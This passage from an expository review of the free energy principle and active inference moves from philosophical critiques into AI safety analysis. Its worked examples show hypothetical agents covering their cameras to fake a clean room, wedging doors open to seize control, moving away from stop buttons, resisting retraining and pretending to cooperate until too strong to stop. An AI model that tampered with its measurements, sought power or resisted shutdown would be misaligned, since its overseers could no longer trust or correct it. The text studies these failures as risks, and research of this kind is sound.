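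Other critics found problems in the mathematics. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) showed that different papers define the blanket in non-equivalent ways, and gave counterexamples to the original proof that internal states appear to infer external ones. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) examined linear systems with random noise, which are some of the simplest to which the principle should apply. The required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings, which excluded the differences between sensing and acting typical of living things. A central step in the argument also required the system to be effectively independent of its past interactions with its surroundings.

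This is a serious restriction for anything with a memory. Suppose the robot read the lobby sign an hour ago and now faces a blank wall, but remembers that the dock is in the east wing. An observer who knows only the current camera image can still learn where the dock is by examining the robot's memory, so the blanket condition fails.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied to Biehl and colleagues that the criticisms concern an early formulation, and discussed which parts of a system can influence which others under the argument. A later version describes whole paths through time instead of states at one moment. Leventov, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), considers this change significant and warns against judging the theory on work from before 2022. The change helps with the robot's memory, because the camera image of the sign is now part of the blanket's path. But the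 new version is meant to cover systems that have no steady state, and such systems have no fixed long-run distribution to read preferences from.

### Why not sit in a dark room?

If organisms minimise surprise, it seems they should find the most predictable place available, ideally an empty, dark room, and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss this puzzle in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), which they wrote as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

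Friston, the physicist, replies that the puzzle confuses how much the sensory input varies, which a dark room reduces to zero, with how surprising the input is under the organism's own model. Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 90% and darkness 10%. In the dark room its surprise is always 2.3 nats. In its usual surroundings, where it sees light 90% of the time, its surprise averages 0.33 nats, so it should leave the dark room. A cave-dwelling animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 99% should stay, and Friston points out that such animals exist.

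The same numbers show a weakness in the reply. A room that is always lit gives the first animal an average surprise of 0.11, which is lower than in its usual surroundings. Minimising surprise under a fixed model is an evidence objective, so it favours the single most expected observation. The animal would therefore choose the lit room over both the dark room and its usual surroundings.

The animal also has to keep expecting light whatever it sees. Suppose it learns by counting, and its 90% probability of light comes from nine memories of light and one of darkness. After 90 more moments in the dark, its probability of darkness is 91%, and its surprise at darkness has fallen to 0.09. An animal that revises its expectations in the normal way gets used to the room. Innate expectations could get the animal out if experience cannot revise them. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*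 (2013) mentions one such expectation, the aversion to dehydration.

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone doubt that it explains anything to say that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will. One could equally say that people give to charity because they predict that they will. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain any behaviour, and Sun and Firestone see the same problem in explaining behaviour by prediction.

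Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that predictions have to be optimistic to drive action. During a famine, for example, the body keeps expecting enough glucose, and the mismatch makes the animal look for food. Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by imagining a room with a thermostat and a drip that meets every bodily need. They doubt that anyone would stay there. Defenders could add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone conclude that the defenders have reintroduced desires without acknowledging it.

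The technical literature supports the charge that whoever writes the model puts the goals in by hand. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018), an agent minimises free energy by representing its surroundings accurately if it is assumed to have no preferences, but if it is assumed to have them, it must also bring about the observations it prefers.

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) use a simulated agent to argue that the paradox instead comes mainly from the traditional assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent that wrongly expects light has a reason to look for it. But a model can be inaccurate in many ways, and this explanation does not determine which inaccuracies an agent's model should have.

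Seth, Millidge and colleagues also reply, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), that an agent that minimises free energy over a long period will leave the room to gather information, because knowing more will reduce its surprise later. They say this curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics. Yet their letter cites *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, in which three of them concluded that the information term is there by construction. Sun and Firestone add that people replay favourite songs without learning anything from them, and that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip despite having little time left to use what they learn.

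### Is the principle unfalsifiable?

Friston grants that nobody could falsify the principle as a piece of mathematics. In the conversation with Thornton and Clark, he calls it a deliberate tautology and compares it to natural selection, in which the fit survive and survival shows that they were fit. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that the real question is whether the tautology is useful. Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries, is also true by mathematics alone, but physicists often encounter it when solving practical problems. Byrnes has not found any claim about how the brain works that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

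He illustrates this with a thermostat, which one can describe as "predicting" a constant temperature and using the heater to make the prediction come true. He then asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, or if two thermostats controlled the same heater. These questions are easy to answer if one thinks of the thermostat as a feedback device, but he expects the language of prediction to make them much harder. That language also hides the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which actually makes predictions.

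Byrnes also suggests testing any claim that the principle implies organisms do X by trying to imagine a very simple thing that keeps itself intact without doing X. By this test, the principle does not imply learning, because an organism in a perfectly uniform environment could survive without learning anything. It does not imply particular goals either, because one creature can persist by seeking light and another by avoiding it.

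Leventov replies that the principle is valuable because it is general. Nobody knows what design the first artificial general intelligence will have, so safety researchers need concepts that apply to any design. He thinks active inference makes these concepts clearer, since it treats goals as beliefs about the future.

He also offers DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which neurons growing in a dish controlled the paddle in a simulated game of *Pong*. The researchers gave the neurons predictable electrical signals after a hit and unpredictable ones after a miss, on the theory that neurons act to make their input more predictable. They reported apparent learning within five minutes. Experiments can refute that theory, so it goes beyond the tautology, and it comes closer than anything else in the dispute to deriving a goal from surprise alone. But the goal of hitting the ball depended on the researchers'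 choice to link hits to predictable signals. Swapping the signals could have led the neurons to miss instead.

Leventov largely agrees with the critics about the origin of goals. He considers active inference a theory of agency that the free energy principle inspired but does not imply. He reads the newer version of the principle as concerning only beliefs about the present, and he finds the usual step from there to expected free energy unconvincing. He therefore treats an agent's preferences as an assumption of active inference that the principle does not have to explain. This position is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the principle determines what an agent wants.

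### Expecting to be warm and wanting to be warm

Someone in a cold house may expect to be warm by eight o'clock because the heating is on a timer. She may also want to be warm. If the house is still cold at eight, she should revise her expectation, which was wrong, but her desire was not wrong and gives her a reason to warm the house. Philosophers call this difference between expectation and desire a difference in direction of fit.

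Many proponents of predictive processing, the family of theories in which the brain works by minimising prediction error, deny that expecting and wanting are different kinds of state. Van de Cruys and colleagues see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a desire differs from an ordinary belief in its precision, which is how much weight it carries against the evidence. In the simplest case, the brain's estimate is an average of the prediction and the sensation, weighted by their precisions. Suppose the brain predicts 21 °C and the skin senses 15 °C. With equal weights, the estimate is 18 °C. If the prediction has nine times the weight, the estimate is 20.4 °C, which is so close to the prediction that the main way left to remove the error is to turn up the heating. On this account, wanting to be warm is expecting warmth with such high precision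 that feeling cold does little to change the expectation.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) point out in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a prediction that works as a desire cannot also work as an accurate belief, because giving the prediction more weight means giving the evidence less. The woman who strongly predicts 21 °C would hardly notice that the room is at 15 °C. But people do track the world while they are changing it. For example, someone reaching for a cup can correct the movement if something knocks her arm. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem for speaking. Yon and colleagues add that people with an addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong urge to take it.

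*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) summarises a related objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose a person drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If she can revise this prediction, she could remove the prediction error by deciding that she is someone who stays thirsty. If she cannot revise it, she will go on drinking after learning that the water is contaminated. Adding exceptions for contaminated water, fasts and everything else would make the prediction impossibly long. If she had separate beliefs and desires, she would only have to stop wanting that water.

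Pessimistic predictions raise the opposite problem. Sun and Firestone imagine someone who predicts that he will drink too much on a night out, so he takes less cash to limit himself. If predictions fulfil themselves, his prediction should make him drink more.

Defenders have several answers. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that predictions about the body's movements are especially good at triggering action, and that the brain also learns when to act and when to revise a prediction. Precision can come from evolution, habit or other people, which is how a hunger striker's ideals can outweigh hunger. *Beyond desire?* (Clark, 2020) describes desires as webs of prior beliefs. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) calls the predictions that take priority "first priors". These answers suggest how a prediction could function as a desire, but something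 still has to give certain predictions priority over others.

Junker and colleagues resolve much of the dispute by distinguishing two theories. In the older one, an agent acts because it makes optimistic predictions, and the objections above apply. In the newer one, the agent scores its plans by expected free energy, and its preferences are separate from its estimate of the current state. It can therefore believe that the room is at 15 °C while preferring 21 °C. In the delivery robot's notation, "I expect to be warm" is part of q(o | π), the observations the agent predicts under a plan, while "I want to be warm" is part of C(o), its preferences. Junker and colleagues conclude that the newer theory contains states that function as desires, whatever its proponents call them. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) also defends the newer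 models as compatible with ordinary talk of beliefs and desires, even though the mathematics has no term called "desire".

This separation makes the strong claim harder to defend. An agent with a single distribution for expectations and preferences might get both from its history. Once the preferences are separate, the agent's knowledge of the world no longer determines them, so they must come from somewhere else.

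### Choosing a goal for a machine

An observer can learn something about what evolution selected for by studying an animal's long-run behaviour, because that behaviour reflects the animal's evolution. A machine's behaviour reflects its design instead, and the designer has to fill in the preference table before the machine first runs, when there is no long-run distribution to study.

Requiring a machine's preferences to equal its long-run distribution does not help a designer choose those preferences. Suppose the delivery robot can move freely between the dock and the lobby, and divides its time to match its preference table. If the designer gives the dock 0.8 and the lobby 0.2, the robot spends 80% of its time at the dock, and an observer recovers the same table. If the designer swaps the numbers, the observer recovers the swapped table. Both robots meet the requirement, as would a robot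 with any other table.

In the 2012 conversation, Thornton made a similar point using four imaginary camera robots meant to film football matches. All four minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, the first robot moves around to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects more texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

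Friston answered that only one of the possible robots would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objected that comparing the robots requires a job for them and a period to average over, and that the theory specifies neither. For Friston, the job is to "minimize free-energy over time, nothing more, and nothing less".

A camera that faces a blank wall and predicts a blank wall makes almost no prediction errors. A broadcaster who wants pictures of football would still reject it. If the broadcaster's choice also counts as minimising free energy, it does so under the broadcaster's own model, which already contains the preference for football.

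Friston also claimed that anyone who specifies an environment can use the principle to work out its best inhabitant. Clark replied that many species share a woodland, and asked what it would mean for one of them to be best. Friston suggested ranking them by average surprise. But an office building can hold a delivery robot, a cleaning robot and a security robot, and the owner could not use that ranking to decide which one to buy.

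Van de Cruys and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that once someone defines an organism and its niche, which gives the organism initial expectations about the states it should inhabit, everything else follows from minimising long-term prediction error. For a machine, writing those initial expectations is the task the designer wanted help with.

A defender of the principle could still include the broadcaster in the cameras' environment. The broadcaster scraps cameras that film badly, so the cameras that last will tend to be ones that film football, and their long-run behaviour will reflect what the broadcaster wants. But this selects for whatever keeps a camera in service, and a camera that was difficult to remove would last just as well as one that filmed football.

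## Would such agents avoid reward hacking, power seeking and resistance to correction?

AI safety researchers worry about reward hacking, which is scoring well without doing what the designer wanted, and power seeking, which is gaining more control over people, resources or surroundings than a task calls for. They also worry about resistance to correction, which is preventing people from stopping or changing a system, as when a camera stays in service because nobody can remove it. Proponents expect active inference to make these failures less likely. No published experiment appears to have tested for any of them in an agent that minimises expected free energy, so the case rests on arithmetic, theory and experiments with related agents.

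### Covering the camera

Suppose a robot has to clean a room and judges the result through its camera. The probability that it will see a clean room is 0.90 if it cleans and 0.99 if it tapes a picture of a clean room over the lens. The table gives the scores under an evidence objective, which makes preferred observations as probable as possible, and a divergence objective, which matches the preference distribution. Lower scores are better.

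| Preference for seeing "clean" | Option | Evidence: −E[ln C(o)] | Divergence: risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Clean the room | 0.35 | 0.021 |
| | Cover the camera | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | Clean the room | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| | Cover the camera | 0.06 | 0 |

The evidence objective favours covering the camera in both cases. The divergence objective narrowly favours cleaning at first, only because 0.90 diverges slightly less from 0.95 than 0.99 does. If the designer cares more about cleanliness and raises the preference to 0.99, covering the camera matches it exactly. Neither score depends on the state of the room.

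*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls this kind of reward hacking wireheading, because the agent interferes with the measurement. In other cases the measurement works, but the designer chose the wrong thing to measure. A better objective can fix those cases, but preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal. This requirement is awkward for active inference, where the purpose of acting is to change what the agent observes.

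*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes Ring and Orseau's general version of the problem, a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. For an agent that maximises reward, the box guarantees the top reward of 1. If P is the probability that the box exists, trying to use it is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), where r is the average reward the agent can earn without the box. If r is 0.8, the agent should use the box once it is more than 83% sure that the box exists, and exploring can make it surer. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for predicting its observations would also use the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) attributes this to the box's output being easier to predict than the world.

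### Does curiosity help?

The one exception Ring and Orseau found was an agent that seeks observations it cannot predict, which would not consistently use the box. This suggests that information gain might protect an active inference agent. Whether it would protect the cleaning robot depends on why the robot sees a clean room only 90% of the time after cleaning.

Suppose the camera is accurate but cleaning fails 10% of the time. The uncovered camera then gives the robot 0.33 nats of information about whether cleaning worked, while the covered camera gives it no information about the room. With a preference of 0.95, the expected free energy is 0.02 for cleaning and 0.08 for covering, so the robot cleans, and the margin is wider than before. But if the preference rises above about 0.974, the robot covers the camera.

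Now suppose cleaning always works, but the camera mistakes shadows for dirt 10% of the time. The robot already knows that the room will be clean, so looking teaches it nothing. Cleaning scores 0.35 and covering the lens scores 0.08. The ambiguity term penalises the uncovered camera for being noisy, so covering the lens with a picture scores better partly because the picture is steady.

Curiosity can also give an agent a reason to try reward hacking. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on whatever somebody types into a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard once to find out, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst of its plausible models, would not. Active inference agents have a novelty bonus for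 untried actions, which pushes them towards taking over the keyboard.

A robot that needs its camera for other things has some reason to leave it uncovered. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this only partly curbs tampering, because the robot could cover a small part of the lens or wait until it had finished everything that required it to see.

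### Preferring a clean room to a clean picture

The designer can instead define the preference over the hidden state, so that the robot prefers the room to be clean. If covering the camera is certain to leave the room dirty, its risk is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0, compared with 0.021 for cleaning. Raising the preference from 0.95 to 0.99 widens the gap, with risks of 4.6 for covering the camera and 0.14 for cleaning.

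Hibbard proposes the same remedy for agents that maximise utility, and illustrates it with his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are in his model of the world. He therefore has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

The remedy works only if the agent's model can distinguish a clean room from a covered camera. Suppose the robot's model contains just two states, "clean" and "dirty", and it learns the effects of its actions by counting which state follows each action. While exploring, it once tapes a picture of a clean room over the lens, and every later image shows a clean room. The robot infers that the room is clean, and learns that taping pictures to the lens is a quick and reliable way to clean rooms. It therefore covers the camera even though its preference is exactly what the designer intended.

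A designer could add a state for "camera covered", but would also have to think of every other way to fool the robot. For agents that learn their own states, Hibbard suggests specifying goals with text, images or other descriptions that the agent matches to structures in its learned model. He accepts that a description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He supports the approach with two examples, not a general proof.

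*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* adds two conditions. The system that scores the agent's beliefs must interpret them correctly, and the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Further training can break the first condition. One version of a cleaning robot's model might represent 90% confidence that the room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and the next version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the robot's preferences were still encoded for the first version, they would then favor a dirty room.

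### Does avoiding surprise lead to power seeking?

An agent that avoids surprise does better in surroundings it can predict, and it can make them more predictable by controlling them. It has reason to prevent more disturbances as it plans further ahead. If this holds for almost any preferences, active inference implies instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

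Suppose the delivery robot uses a corridor with a door that people sometimes close, so its parcels arrive on time only 80% of the time. Wedging the door open would raise that to 99%. If the designer gives "on time" a preference of 0.95, the risk is 0.14 for leaving the door alone and 0.02 for wedging it. The robot therefore wedges the door open, which takes control of it away from the people in the building, though nobody gave the robot a preference for control.

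With a target of 0.8, leaving the door alone has no risk and wedging it has a risk of 0.18. A modest target therefore removes the incentive to wedge the door, as proponents say it should, and in this example any target below about 0.91 does so. But in a building where the door never closes, a robot with a target of 0.8 would have a reason to deliver some parcels late.

*Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, an AI safety forum post, tries to define power as predictability. Its example is a chess game in which Alice gains power by reducing the uncertainty that Bob's choices add to the game. Her power would be greatest if she could read his mind. This definition confuses prediction with control, because Alice could read in Bob's mind that he is about to checkmate her and still be unable to stop him.

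The difference between prediction and control showed up clearly when Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, trained deep reinforcement learning agents without any outside reward. One of their test worlds had an empty room and a busy room with moving particles. The agent could see only a small area around itself, and could permanently stop a particle by tagging it. What it did depended on its objective:

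- Agents that minimised the surprise of their observations often hid in the empty room.
- Agents that sought information about hidden states found the particles and watched them.
- Agents that tried to keep their beliefs concentrated on a few hidden states over time found the particles and stopped them.

The third kind of agent also shot monsters in a video game and froze a bouncing box in a simulated room. A variant that combined stability with information gain tended to pin the box against a wall instead, perhaps because a box that could still move a little gave it more information. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several such robots together would probably learn to trap or disable each other. A robot might also trap or destroy nearby living things unless it estimated that cooperating with them would better avoid future uncertainty.

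These were not active inference agents, but their objectives resemble parts of expected free energy. The objective that led to watching corresponds to the information term alone. The objective that led to trapping rewards an agent for staying close to its past states. Similarly, agents that learn preferences from experience come to prefer whatever they encounter often.

An earlier method from some of the same researchers shows that this can produce useful behaviour. In *SMiRL* (2019), Berseth, Geng and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching states that were probable given what they had seen so far in the episode. Without any other reward, the agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, dodge fireballs and keep a simulated human body from falling off a cliff. The method suits unstable environments, where things go wrong unless the agent acts, because in a stable one the agent can avoid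 surprise by doing very little. Offices and hospitals are unstable, and much of their instability comes from people.

In the few relevant simulations, agents that do minimise expected free energy behaved more passively. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), such agents visited only part of a grid world. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), they saved energy, favoured reliable observations and settled into a stable pattern. This looks more like staying in a dark room to avoid surprise than seeking power, but neither simulation tested for power seeking.

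Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make a stronger theoretical claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward, and a version of it that learns by predicting its own actions. They argue that planning in such agents is equivalent to minimising expected free energy, and that the agents seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. They measure power as empowerment, which is how much an agent's choice of actions can influence what happens next. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent that values empowerment goes to the one where it has more options.

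Their equations do not establish that the agent seeks more power. They write empowerment as the sum of two terms: how accurately the agent predicts its own best actions, and how much those actions influence the future. Learning improves the first term, and the second stays the same. The agent therefore gets a better estimate of the control it has, without necessarily gaining more.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues, more modestly, that an agent that has to keep itself intact benefits from controlling the parts of its surroundings that could damage it, and should avoid situations that reduce its future options. The paper adds that planning over a short time generally leads to different actions from planning over a long one, so a designer might limit power seeking by limiting how far ahead the agent plans, though the agent would also plan worse.

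An agent's surroundings can also limit how much control it seeks. Control takes energy, and commenters on the chess post point out that agents that deal with each other repeatedly often gain more by cooperating. The post's author replies that a capable AI could pretend to cooperate until it was too strong to stop.

Philosophers also dispute how much instrumental convergence predicts. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the inference that many agents are likely to pursue power because it would help with many goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea, but concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. According to that paper, the idea probably predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. For the robot at the door, the answer depended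 on whether its designer chose 0.8 or 0.95.

### Will the agent let people switch it off?

Wen claims that minimising surprise makes an agent corrigible, or willing to accept correction, but this depends on the agent's preferences. Suppose a supervisor reaches for a robot's stop button. The robot will certainly be stopped if it stays still, but has a 95% chance of continuing to run if it moves away.

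| Preference for "stopped" | Risk of staying still | Risk of moving away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.2 |

The robot resists in the first case and complies in the last. Even a robot with no preference either way moves out of reach, because the less certain outcome better matches its 50/50 distribution.

The robot with a preference of 0.99 for stopping has a different fault, since it would try to stop even when nobody had asked it to. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes deliberately giving an AI system a similar preference. If its main goal was to be turned off, the system would shut itself down once it was capable enough to do so. One danger is that it might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure its shutdown succeeded.

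A designer could make the preference depend on context, as with the simulated car that crosses a solid line only in an emergency. The robot would prefer "stopped" if someone presses the button, and "running" otherwise. But this preference only covers what happens after the press. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists further requirements, including that the agent neither prevent nor cause the press, and that it ensure any new agents it creates are corrigible too. A robot that also prefers to deliver its parcels has a reason to keep people away from the button, because it cannot deliver anything once it has stopped. Information gain gives it another reason, because it learns nothing while switched off.

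*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising the total of a single reward cannot meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of problems with hidden states and a shutdown action. The paper instead proposes ranking several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. The theorem does not directly cover expected free energy, which includes information gain as well as a reward. But expected free energy also adds everything into one score, so a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a preference for obeying. The arcade-playing agent is closer to the strict ordering because it never enters a punished state.

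People may also want to correct an agent by retraining it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent with goals defined over its beliefs may try to preserve its current model, because a retrained version could interpret the same goals differently. Defining the cleaning robot's preferences over hidden states removed its reason to cover the camera, but may give it a reason to resist retraining. The paper's solution is to have the agent plan as if its current model will choose all its future actions, so it has no reason to protect that model.

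### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a better reason for an agent to accept correction. In its model, a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants can benefit from letting the person decide.

Suppose a plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the robot is 60% sure that it is good. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the person allows the plan only if it is good, the average is 6. An active inference agent would have an additional reason to wait, because the person's decision would give it 0.67 nats of information about what they want.

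Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, and the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 7.9, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. It would also learn very little by waiting. The protection is therefore weakest when the agent is confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

The result also depends on the robot already trying to do what the person wants, and *Corrigibility Transformation* describes achieving this as a difficult open problem. Da Costa and colleagues try to meet this condition by designing an agent that infers people's preferences from their behaviour. But a robot given a preference table for parcels or clean rooms does not meet it, however uncertain the robot is about the building.

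*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that people need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong, such as a mistake in the robot's starting beliefs about what people want. It recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system has large errors. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. An active inference agent could include such a module, but the safety would come from the module and the agent's preferences about it.

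### Can uncertainty prevent over-optimisation?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. An image of a clean room is normally good evidence that the room is clean, but it is no evidence once a robot has learned to fake the image. Millidge suggests well-calibrated uncertainty about the goal and softer objectives as remedies.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that its instructions mean people only want the room to look clean on camera, and a 10% chance that they want it to be hygienic. Cleaning is worth 8 either way. Covering the camera is worth 10 under the first interpretation and −50 under the second, for a weighted average of 4, so the robot cleans. If it were 99% sure of the first interpretation, the average would rise to 9.4 and it would cover the camera.

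The size of the possible loss also matters. If covering the camera were worth only −5 under the second interpretation, its average at 90% certainty would be 8.5, and the robot would cover it. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a forum post, makes this objection more generally. An agent that averages over many possible goals may sacrifice the true one if doing so benefits enough of the others, and in the worst case a goal with a probability below one half is not guaranteed any weight. A commenter argues that the losses will probably be limited if people's true values include steep penalties for losing something important, as in the version with −50.

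The post also points out that the correct interpretation has to be among those the agent considers. If the designer never thought of hygiene, the robot can divide its belief carefully among several wrong interpretations and still cover the camera. An agent is calibrated if events it considers 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Calibration depends on experience, so it gives little protection in extreme situations that the agent has rarely or never met.

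Uncertainty about goals also differs from uncertainty about consequences, which can make an untried plan look safer than a familiar one. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) nevertheless describes active inference agents as risk-averse, because they avoid choices that could lead to a large loss even when the average payoff is neutral. This depends on the preference distribution. If log preference rises linearly with money, a sure payoff of zero and a coin toss to win or lose 10 score the same, provided that neither teaches the agent anything. The paper acknowledges that a designer can produce the same caution in a reward-maximising agent by adjusting the reward function.

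Softer objectives are meant for cases where the agent's beliefs about its goal are unreliable. *AISC team report*, on a 2023 research project, argues that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true goal doesn't need them, because maximising the expected value is already the best procedure. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* favours quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best 10% of a set of ordinary plans. If one in a thousand ordinary plans involves covering the camera, the robot will choose such a plan at most 1% of the time. This limit holds because the agent starts with ordinary plans, among which covering the camera is rare. An active inference agent also chooses with some randomness, but it usually gives every listed plan the same starting weight, however unusual the plan is. With a preference of 0.95, the evidence objective and a precision of 1, the cleaning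 robot would cover its camera 57% of the time.

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they penalize it for diverging from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds that this penalty works if errors in the reward are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original.

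Suppose the original model gives a useless response once in a million times, and the reward function mistakenly assigns it a value of 10,000. Raising its frequency to 1% adds about 100 to the average reward but increases the divergence from the original model by only 0.08 nats. A preference distribution built from the same reward would have a related problem, because the conversion formula takes the exponential of the reward. A large enough error gives the useless response nearly all the probability, and an agent that matched the distribution would produce it nearly every time.

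## Can active inference scale with neural networks?

A textbook agent scores every possible plan. With 4 actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 plans of 4 steps, but 1,048,576 plans of 10 steps. The agent's tables grow quickly too. If the delivery robot keeps track of 10 yes-or-no facts about its building, such as whether each door is open, there are 1,024 possible states, and table B, which gives the effects of actions, needs about 4.2 million numbers. With 20 facts, it needs 4.4 trillion. A designer can shrink the table by separating facts that don't affect each other, but this helps little with camera images. Even a black-and-white image of 64 by 80 pixels has 2^5,120 possible versions, a number with more than 1,500 digits, and table A would need an entry for each.

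In *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*, Murata (2026) describes agents built from such tables as limited to toy problems like the T-maze. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* says that most of these models start with the true A and B, which a robot in a real building would have to learn.

### Searching fewer plans

One remedy is to build plans one action at a time and spend most of the effort on the promising ones. Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, did this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. At each branch, the agent follows the action with the highest priority:

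priority = −(average G so far) + c × (probability from a policy network) / (1 + number of tries)

The policy network estimates which actions are worth considering, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the network gives "left" and "right" 0.5 each. The agent has simulated "left" nine times, with an average G of 2.0, and "right" once, with a G of 2.1. The priorities are −1.95 and −1.85, so the agent looks further into "right", even though "left" has the lower, and therefore better, average. It predicts the next state, scores it, and adds the score to every earlier step on that branch. The search ends when one action is clearly ahead or the agent reaches its search limit.

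Sophisticated inference, which lets the delivery robot plan to read the sign and then go where it points, also searches a tree. The tree in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) branches on observations as well as actions, so it is much larger. With 4 actions and 3 possible observations after each, it has 20,736 branches after 4 steps and about 62 billion after 10.

*On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes this growth as a problem even for short plans and proposes planning backwards from the last step, which makes the work grow only in proportion to the number of steps, states and actions. For 10 steps, 1,024 states and 4 actions, this takes about 41,000 evaluations. Long plans become practical, but the number of states still doubles with every yes-or-no fact the designer adds.

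Designers can also train a network to propose actions directly, so that the agent does most of its computation during training instead of before each decision. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) describes a similar shortcut for perception. A network makes a first guess about the hidden state and ordinary inference refines it. The refinement takes less computation as the network improves.

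### Replacing the tables with networks

Deep active inference uses neural networks for most of the textbook agent's parts. Designs vary, but this is a typical arrangement:

| Textbook part | Replacement | What the replacement does |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the hidden state | Encoder | Turns an image into a belief about the state |
| A (states to observations) | Decoder | Turns a state into a predicted image |
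| B (effects of actions) | Transition network | Predicts the next state from the current state and an action |
| Scoring every plan | Critic network or tree search | Estimates the expected free energy of each action |
| E (habits) | Policy network | Proposes actions |
| C (preferences) | Usually no network | The designer supplies a target, such as a reward or a goal image |

A hidden state is now a list of learned numbers, ten of them in Fountas and colleagues' agent.

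The agent trains these networks on its stored experience. The encoder forms a belief about the current image, and the transition network predicts the next state from that belief and the action taken. The encoder then receives the next image and forms a new belief, from which the decoder reconstructs the image. Training adjusts the networks to lower the variational free energy. Complexity now measures how much the new belief differs from the prediction, and accuracy measures how well the reconstruction matches the image.

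Machine-learning researchers already used this quantity, with the sign reversed, to train networks that compress and reconstruct images, so the perception half of a deep active inference agent is standard deep learning in different notation.

### The first deep agents

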